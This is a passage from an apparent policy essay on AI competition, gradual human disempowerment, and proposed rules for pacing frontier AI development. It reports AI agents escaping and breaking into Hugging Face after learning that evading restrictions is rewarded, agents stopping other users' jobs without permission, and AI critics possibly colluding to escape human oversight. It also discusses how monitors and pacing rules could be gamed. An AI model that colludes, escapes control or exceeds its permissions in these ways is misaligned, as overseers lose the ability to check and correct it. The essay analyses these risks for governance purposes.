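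In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson similarly writes that nobody has produced data showing a rise in the harm that small groups can do with guns, poison, germs or hacking, and warns against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely cases. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares the fear of a badly upset balance to failed predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. People adapted to expensive oil, and they would probably spend more on defence if attacks became common. But adaptation takes time, and enough people must survive the first attacks to learn from them.

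### What evidence would settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements can be tested. Several teams could search the same important software with the strongest available AI. If they all found nearly the same flaws, and later searches found few new ones, defenders would be close to the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. If each team kept finding different flaws, attackers would still have the advantage. For biology, the key comparison is between how quickly a new pathogen spreads and how quickly people can detect it and protect themselves. Hanson's missing data would also help, especially if they covered failed attacks as well as successful ones.

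Researchers could also test binding promises. One developer would try to prove to a sceptical rival which model it was running and what that model would refuse to do, while a third team tried to fake such a proof. If the third team consistently failed, the case for peace among rival superintelligences would be much stronger, but if it often succeeded, peace would depend on power shifting slowly enough for rivals to adjust.

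A few years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten such years are consistent with an annual risk as high as 26 percent. Even the eight decades since 1945 without a nuclear war rule out only an average annual risk above about 4 percent. At 4 percent a year, a catastrophe within a century would be almost certain.

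## Whether peaceful competition among AI systems erodes human control

People could lose control of their future even if rival superintelligences never fought and none of them tried to seize power. Organisations that let AI make more of their decisions may outcompete those that wait for people to decide. Each handover could make sense to whoever approves it, but after enough of them, people might be unable to take back control.

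### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story of a "production web". Competing software companies sell AI that manages staff better than human managers do, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate so quickly that they come to trade mainly with each other, and eventually they can build almost anything without outside help. Their workers retire on generous terms. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court, and even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms then gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

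Critch retells the story with different actors. In one version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of losing their business. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production, whoever supplies it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one firm's AI would therefore not change the outcome unless the competitive pressure on all the firms also fell.

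One weakness of the story is that an AI that faithfully served its firm's shareholders would not destroy the air they breathe, and would presumably warn the board long before that. Perhaps the board had told it to stop asking for approval, because every meeting took time and rivals had already stopped holding them. That explains how a firm could drift away from what its owners want. It explains less convincingly why the AI would let them die, which seems to require an AI that had bad goals from the start.

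Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A government funded by oil revenue already has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could put every government in that position by letting it tax AI companies instead of workers and use machines as police. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and enforce the laws.

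Losses in one area could then spread to others, as companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, people struggle to afford necessities in a world that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

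### How it might happen in the software industry

Software is further along this path than most industries. At first, AI writes the code and people read it. The firm works faster but no longer has an author who knows why each line is there. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Half said each developer was submitting at least 25 percent more changes than before adopting AI tools. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

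Next, AI takes over code review. Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who can each read 20 changes a week, so it can release 200. A rival that has its ten reviewers read only the riskiest tenth of changes, and leaves the rest to AI, can release 2,000. In Kerner's survey, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 45 percent called review the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organisations had AI agents review code that those agents had written. Such self-review lacks a second reader who does not share the author's blind spots.

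After a while nobody understands the whole product. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Anthropic's coding tool, and nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line of AI-generated code, but now thinks this is unnecessary as long as a person is still responsible for deciding whether to release each change (*The Code Nobody Reads*, 2026). That person can refuse a release, but may have little to base the decision on except another AI's summary.

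Most of the remaining steps toward losing human control have not happened yet. If AI can work out what customers want and release it within the hour, a firm that waits for a weekly human decision will lose business, because the last person with a veto slows it down. Firms also save money by hiring fewer beginners. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that people learn to check expert work by doing routine work first, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future checkers. Simulated practice might replace some of that experience.

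By then, a firm that wanted people to go back to reading everything would need 100 reviewers instead of ten. Its product would cost more and arrive later, and customers could not see the extra understanding they were paying for. It might not find the reviewers, since its rivals would have stopped training them too.

### Why each firm goes further than all of them would like

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a similar problem in which the shared loss is money. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm in the industry. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, s, but with N equal firms it bears only one Nth of the lost sales, ℓ. If k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

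(s − ℓ/N)/k,

whereas the share that would maximise their joint profits is

(s − ℓ)/k.

Measure everything in units of one worker's wage. In the paper's illustration, AI does a task for 30 percent of the wage, so s is 0.7, and each replaced worker costs the industry 0.35 in sales. With k set to 1, the results are:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit, as a share of the original wage bill |
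|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

When very many firms compete, automation goes twice as far as the owners would like, and the owners' entire gain disappears. As in the prisoner's dilemma, understanding the problem does not help, and a voluntary agreement would not hold.

The model simplifies by assuming that all firms are identical and that their owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Its logic would apply to human oversight if the benefits of oversight were spread across firms as widely as lost sales are in the model. The benefits of training reviewers are spread almost that widely, because reviewers can go on to work for anyone. But a firm has a good reason to keep people reading its code if unread code could bankrupt it.

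### Whether AI systems would check one another

If people can no longer check AI themselves, they could have AI systems check each other. But the systems might share an interest in escaping oversight and cover for one another. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can make such collusion very difficult. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes how an organisation might do this. Some AIs compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, advised by AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out small parts of the chosen plan, and separate systems monitor them and report to people.

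Collusion is hardest among many AIs that have different training and tasks, communicate little, have few repeated dealings with each other, and know little about their situation, particularly when a single honest one can expose the rest. If each of ten critics independently has a 70 percent chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all ten do so is about 3 percent. Drexler adds that designers would want most of these conditions anyway, because varied critics catch more mistakes.

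But if the ten critics are copies of one model, the chance may still be 70 percent. Very capable AIs might also collude without exchanging a message. If each could work out that the others would reason as it did, and all would do better without human overseers, each might stay silent and expect the rest to do the same. Limiting what each AI knows makes this harder, but nobody can yet test such limits on superintelligent systems. Competition also discourages these limits, since a company gets more out of agents that share information and remember past work.

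AI systems can also fail together without any intention to deceive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Likely causes include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

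Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters for checking. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 3.3 percent, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2 percent.

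Those two correlations are averages from tests of 15 open-weight models. Researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models judged true was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another way of reading the activity, the share was slightly higher across families. Buying a checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard unless the checker is also more accurate.

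Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, both have made a mistake. But if both consistently say 61 is larger, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a correct answer. These tests used fixed claims and measured mistakes, so they provide little evidence about deliberate collusion. But they cast doubt on the assumption that critics make errors independently, which is why ten critics would be much safer than one.

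### One agent for each user or one for everyone

AI systems that serve different people may also get in each other's way. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. They ran five leading models through 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.
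- Programmers needed changes tested and merged before a deadline, with limited testing machines.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups used personal assistants to place a shared food order or make a booking, and one member had a special request.

The team members could message each other. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

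| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal assistant setting, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams. When agents could not communicate, the teams failed almost completely in both the personal assistant and computing settings.

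The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. When they shared a computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. At the clinic, when Opus 5's agents failed to book a patient in time, they usually had all the facts about the patient but avoided moving a routine appointment to make room. Personal assistants often placed the order before reading a message they had already received.

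Good rules prevented many of these failures, even with the work still divided among many agents. After the researchers told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard from other callers, Opus 5's teams succeeded 95 percent of the time, more than the single agent without those instructions. In the computing setting, adding a team leader helped at every size. When the researchers reran failed group orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without the block.

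The comparison applies best to companies whose employees or customers all have their own agents, and is much weaker evidence about rival states. The single agent in the experiment received everyone's requests and had no reason to favour anybody, whereas rival governments would first have to agree on who controlled such an agent and trust one another not to lie to it. States and companies also have contracts, reputations and years in which to learn from failure. The study measured how well a group divided something scarce, not whether people could still overrule their agents. It suggests that peaceful, well-meaning agents will not coordinate well by default, but it does not show that one AI should run the world.

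### Whether ownership, taxes and regulation would keep people in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that competition alone would disempower everybody. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI and other capital, and those owners are people. They could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. The change would also be gradual enough for people to notice and respond, with help from honest AI.

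Davidson finds it more plausible that a few owners and officials would keep power while everyone else lost it. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and governments, and they could coordinate to protect themselves. Davidson roughly guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

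Legal ownership may not bring control either. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how much it collects or how the government spends it. An owner who signs whatever the AI recommends could end up in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution. Income from AI would also protect people only as long as courts and governments enforced people's claims to it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state when the state needs them less.

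In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a basic income or a tax on profits would not change a firm's incentive to automate, and giving workers shares in their firms would reduce excess automation but not eliminate it. A tax on each automated task can eliminate it. With five firms and the numbers used above, a tax of 28 percent of a worker's wage does this, cutting automation from 63 to 35 percent. A similar charge on decisions that no person has reviewed could make human review competitive, though firms might then pay people to approve decisions without reviewing them.

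Regulators could instead reserve some decisions for people. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests keeping AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum, creating independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and building public AI so that citizens do not depend entirely on companies. Such rules would bind all domestic firms equally, but not foreign ones. In one of Critch's stories, countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and prosper, and stricter countries loosen their own rules or lose influence.

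A single world power would have no foreign rivals to keep up with, and a monopolist in the layoff model stops automating where its owners want it to, though it does so to protect its sales rather than anyone's right to decide. A single power could also replace its officials and police with AI that never refused an order, though perhaps more slowly than competing powers would. Human choice could therefore disappear under one ruler who did not want it, or among many powers because any that kept it would fall behind.

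### What a merely peaceful order lacks

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines effective human agency as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Delegating work to AI or depending on it does not remove that ability. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose that ability and have no realistic way to regain it.

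An order of many competing powers could therefore be peaceful, rich and lasting without being under human control. The powers might trade and keep their treaties for a century while nobody could change what any of them did. In a stable order that people still controlled, the powers would also preserve people's means of correcting them. Voters or owners could change an AI system's goals and have the change take effect. Enough people or independent systems would understand the system's work to notice when something had gone wrong, and no power could gain a lasting advantage by abolishing these checks.

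Governments could test whether people can still take control back from AI systems before they need to. They might order a hospital network or a tax office to reverse a major decision by its AI, or to run for a week with people in charge. If the service got slower but the staff coped, the handover to AI would still be reversible. If nobody knew how to run the service, or the operator could not comply without losing its customers to a rival, people would already have lost control of it, even if the AI had never done anything they disliked.

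## Rules that would let companies slow down together

Many of the dangers described so far would shrink if all the leading companies slowed down at once. A single company's restraint does much less, since in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common limit. A rule could let competitors slow down together, but it would have to meet four conditions:

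- It binds every serious competitor. Otherwise a company outside the rule can take customers and researchers from the companies inside it.
- It limits something that determines speed. A company can hire auditors and publish reports without developing AI any more slowly.
- Outsiders can check compliance, so that nobody cheats merely because they suspect their rivals of cheating.
- Breaking it does not pay.

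The last condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. If cheating is worth G to a company and inspectors catch it with probability q, a fine F deters it only if

qF > G.

Suppose a secret head start is worth $500 million and inspectors catch half of all cheats. The fine then has to exceed $1 billion to deter cheating. If inspectors caught 90 percent, about $560 million would be enough. A regulator could also reduce the gain from cheating, for example by banning any use of a model built in secret.

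### How the companies came to ask for limits

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that competitive pressure stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement doesn't call for an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier to sign. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

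In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should start slowing down now. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The escape of OpenAI's agents had also shown how a misaligned swarm might behave. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. Even an extra year or two, spent on making AI safer, could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei proposed three steps:

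1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

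On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

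The accord meets few of the four conditions. It does not limit speed, and Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's leadership and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the text, which contains no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

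The accord provides for outside auditors, but they report to the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied to critics that existing laws would punish companies for neglecting safety. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after harm has occurred, which would be too late for a catastrophe.

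In October Anthropic gave six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These embedded evaluators could check whether companies follow a rule that slows them down, though their presence alone slows nobody. Redactions would matter less here than they did for METR's October assessment, from which Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence. To reassure a rival, an evaluator would only have to confirm that a company had kept to a limit, which need not reveal how its models work. However, each company invited the evaluators in and could end the arrangement.

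On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would make evaluators compulsory. It has five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
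- The government paces the frontier more generally.

The law would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. It could meet the conditions on membership and penalties, at least among American companies. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, so opponents attack policies nobody proposed and supporters promise benefits that might never come. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives. Developers and researchers have suggested at least four ways to do this: waiting periods, caps on research computing, approval based on a safety case, and direct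 limits on capability.

### Waiting periods

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could still test the model during this period, and researchers would have time to find its flaws before it influenced later models.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length multiplied by the number of models. Take the earlier example of runaway progress, in which each generation needs the same amount of work but does research twice as fast as the last. Suppose each new model now has to wait two months before it can do research:

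| Generation | Month of arrival without the rule | Month of arrival with the rule | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 14 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 15 | 3.4 |

The lab keeps working with its previous model while it waits, so the second generation is only one month late. After four two-month waits, the fifth generation is only 3.4 months late, rather than eight. The rule still changes the outcome a great deal, because without it every later generation would arrive before month 12, however many there were.

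The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. The figures for the two automation milestones come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Those for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the project's takeoff model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
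|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for a 60- to 90-day wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimate for a 14-day wait assumes that the rule stays in force throughout takeoff. The figures also depend on the forecasters' view that AI will soon do most AI research. If AI contributes less than they expect, a lab loses less by leaving its newest model idle, so the delay is shorter. But there is also less runaway acceleration to prevent.

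Even the longer waiting period would therefore not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, as Gould and Bostock point out. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The comparison fits the example above, but the waiting period would do little to slow progress in the months before AI takes over most of the research.

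Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment, for models that advance the frontier. It has also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), this let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. The extra security may be the main benefit, because Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though that estimate may be slightly too low.

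A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which helps explain why it would recommend a wait of 60 to 90 days for everybody but adopt one of 14 days for itself. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, a figure Gan assumed. At that rate, a four-week delay by Anthropic would raise a rival's odds against it by about 7 percent, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would raise them by 30 to 45 percent.

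Embedded evaluators could check whether a company is observing a waiting period by examining records of which model did which work. Deciding what counts as a new model is harder. A company might upgrade a model in many small steps and claim that none was significant enough to start the waiting period. It could also have the new model do research labeled as safety work that makes later models stronger, or use the new model's answers to train an older one that is still allowed to do research. A rule would have to cover all of these cases and include penalties, which Anthropic's voluntary version lacks.

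### Caps on research computing

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Companies would then shift chips from capability research to serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

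| Use | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Running safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to put stronger rules in place.

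A cap on the share of computing power a company uses for research loses its effect as the company buys more chips. If a company cuts that share from 64 to 15 percent, its research has about a quarter of the computing power it had before. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, its research has as much as before in a little over a year. A regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap, or limit the amount of computing power instead of the share.

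Of the four kinds of limit, a cap probably acts most directly on speed. Unlike a waiting period, it works even while people still do most of the research. Companies also lose less than they would under a pause, because they can sell the computing power they take away from research. Chips and electricity bills are easier to count than ideas, so an auditor can at least tell how much computing power a company has.

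It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A company might label an experiment safety research, or learn from its customers' conversations and count the computing power as customer service. It might also do its research more efficiently, which would be legal but would shorten the delay. Larsen and Dean's disclosures would also show rivals roughly how fast each company was moving. That could build trust early in a race but make its last stage more dangerous.

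### Approval based on a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause harm or escape human control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors of its safety case before it deploys a model. If the auditors are not convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns.

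This approach is attractive because, unlike caps and waiting periods, it slows a company only when its model seems dangerous. A company that finds a cheap way to make AI safe can go faster, which gives companies a reason to invest in safety. Amodei likewise favours blocking models that pass a capability threshold unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. The companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since inconclusive tests were one reason it dropped its promise to pause.

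The approval might also come too late. A company that withholds a dangerous model may already have made discoveries that thieves can steal. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only at the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Requiring approval before training or internal use, as Amodei proposes, would move the check earlier but would not make it any easier to judge whether a model is too dangerous.

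Safety cases are therefore the hardest of these rules to check. Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a company had complied, which would make any penalty hard to impose. Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government the power to block models. Contested decisions seem unavoidable, but a company that judges its own safety case has even more reason than the government to approve it.

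### Limits on perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as a measure, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the n tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, its perplexity is

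(p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The pretraining loss discussed earlier is the logarithm of perplexity. Since lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every model until its developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

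A limit on perplexity has practical advantages. Perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and it improves gradually, so a regulator could see a lab approaching the limit. An evaluator with access to the model could measure perplexity on a secret text without judging a long argument about safety.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

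Perplexity is a poor measure of how well an agent plans, uses tools or works for hours without losing track of its task. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss showed that prediction and general capability have already diverged there. A limit based on perplexity could therefore stop a lab whose models had not become much more dangerous, or fail to stop a lab whose models had.

A lab could game a perplexity test simply by changing how its model divides up text. If a text has 100 tokens and a model's perplexity on it is 10, dividing the same text into 125 tokens gives a perplexity of 6.3, even though the model assigns the whole text the same probability as before. A lab could use larger tokens to raise the perplexity and make its model appear less capable. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would fix this. It would be harder to stop a lab from deliberately making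 a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test while keeping its other skills.

The effect on reinforcement learning may be the most serious problem. A lab that had reached the limit could not improve its model's predictions, but it could still train the model to solve problems and act as an agent. The rule would then change how labs made progress more than how fast they made it. It might also make their models less safe, since one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned in training that getting around restrictions could be rewarded.

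Perplexity is the easiest of these limits to measure but a poor guide to danger. It might work better as one of several warning signs than as the only limit. The proposal also relies on labs agreeing to it, so on its own it would not bind a lab that refused or punish one that cheated.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to improve the whole industry by example. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can use them, and tries to attract staff and customers by acting responsibly. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of some good practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

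Several events fit this account. OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic doing so, and other companies had earlier copied Anthropic's safety framework. But these precautions involve little sacrifice, so the 14-day waiting period is a better test of the strategy because it slows a company's own research.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also involves a tradeoff, because a company at the front has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the harm from racing outweighs the benefit of better practices. Amodei says the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that is not in the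 lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all of its influence.

Other critics think the steps are far too small. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which nobody can stop it. If all progress ceased during each 14-day wait, the rule would delay that point by 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

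Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and doubts that any slowdown within the United States can make the risk very small. He thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

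This disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is. If another year of work on current models would solve most of it, as Amodei hopes, a cap and a waiting period might together provide enough time. If it would take ten years, they would be useful mainly as practice and to gain time for stronger measures. Nobody has good enough evidence to settle this, which is an argument for rules that a regulator can tighten quickly.

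Other critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. The charge is stronger against some rules than others. A large company can more easily afford auditors, evaluators and long safety cases than a small one can. Under a cap of 15 percent, the company with the most chips would also keep the largest research programme. But a waiting period that applies only to frontier models slows the leader while its followers catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a leading company. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, though a fast-growing newcomer could then use the exemption to avoid the rule.

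### Why companies cannot simply agree

Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agreed to improve their competing products more slowly would look much like a cartel that limits output to keep prices up. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

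A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that such competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would have a better case for shared safety standards, which can benefit customers, than for an agreed speed of development.

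Under competition law, a company may slow down on its own, and competitors may lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety. That is true of steps such as admitting evaluators, but the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November depend on an agreement between labs. Those limits would carry much less legal risk if Congress authorised them or a regulator imposed them.

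Competition law also affects how companies could check on one another. Rivals that exchange detailed plans for their research and computing power may find it easier to collude on prices and products. An independent auditor could collect this information and tell the companies only whether each one had complied.

### What state laws require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, none of which limits how fast companies may develop it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

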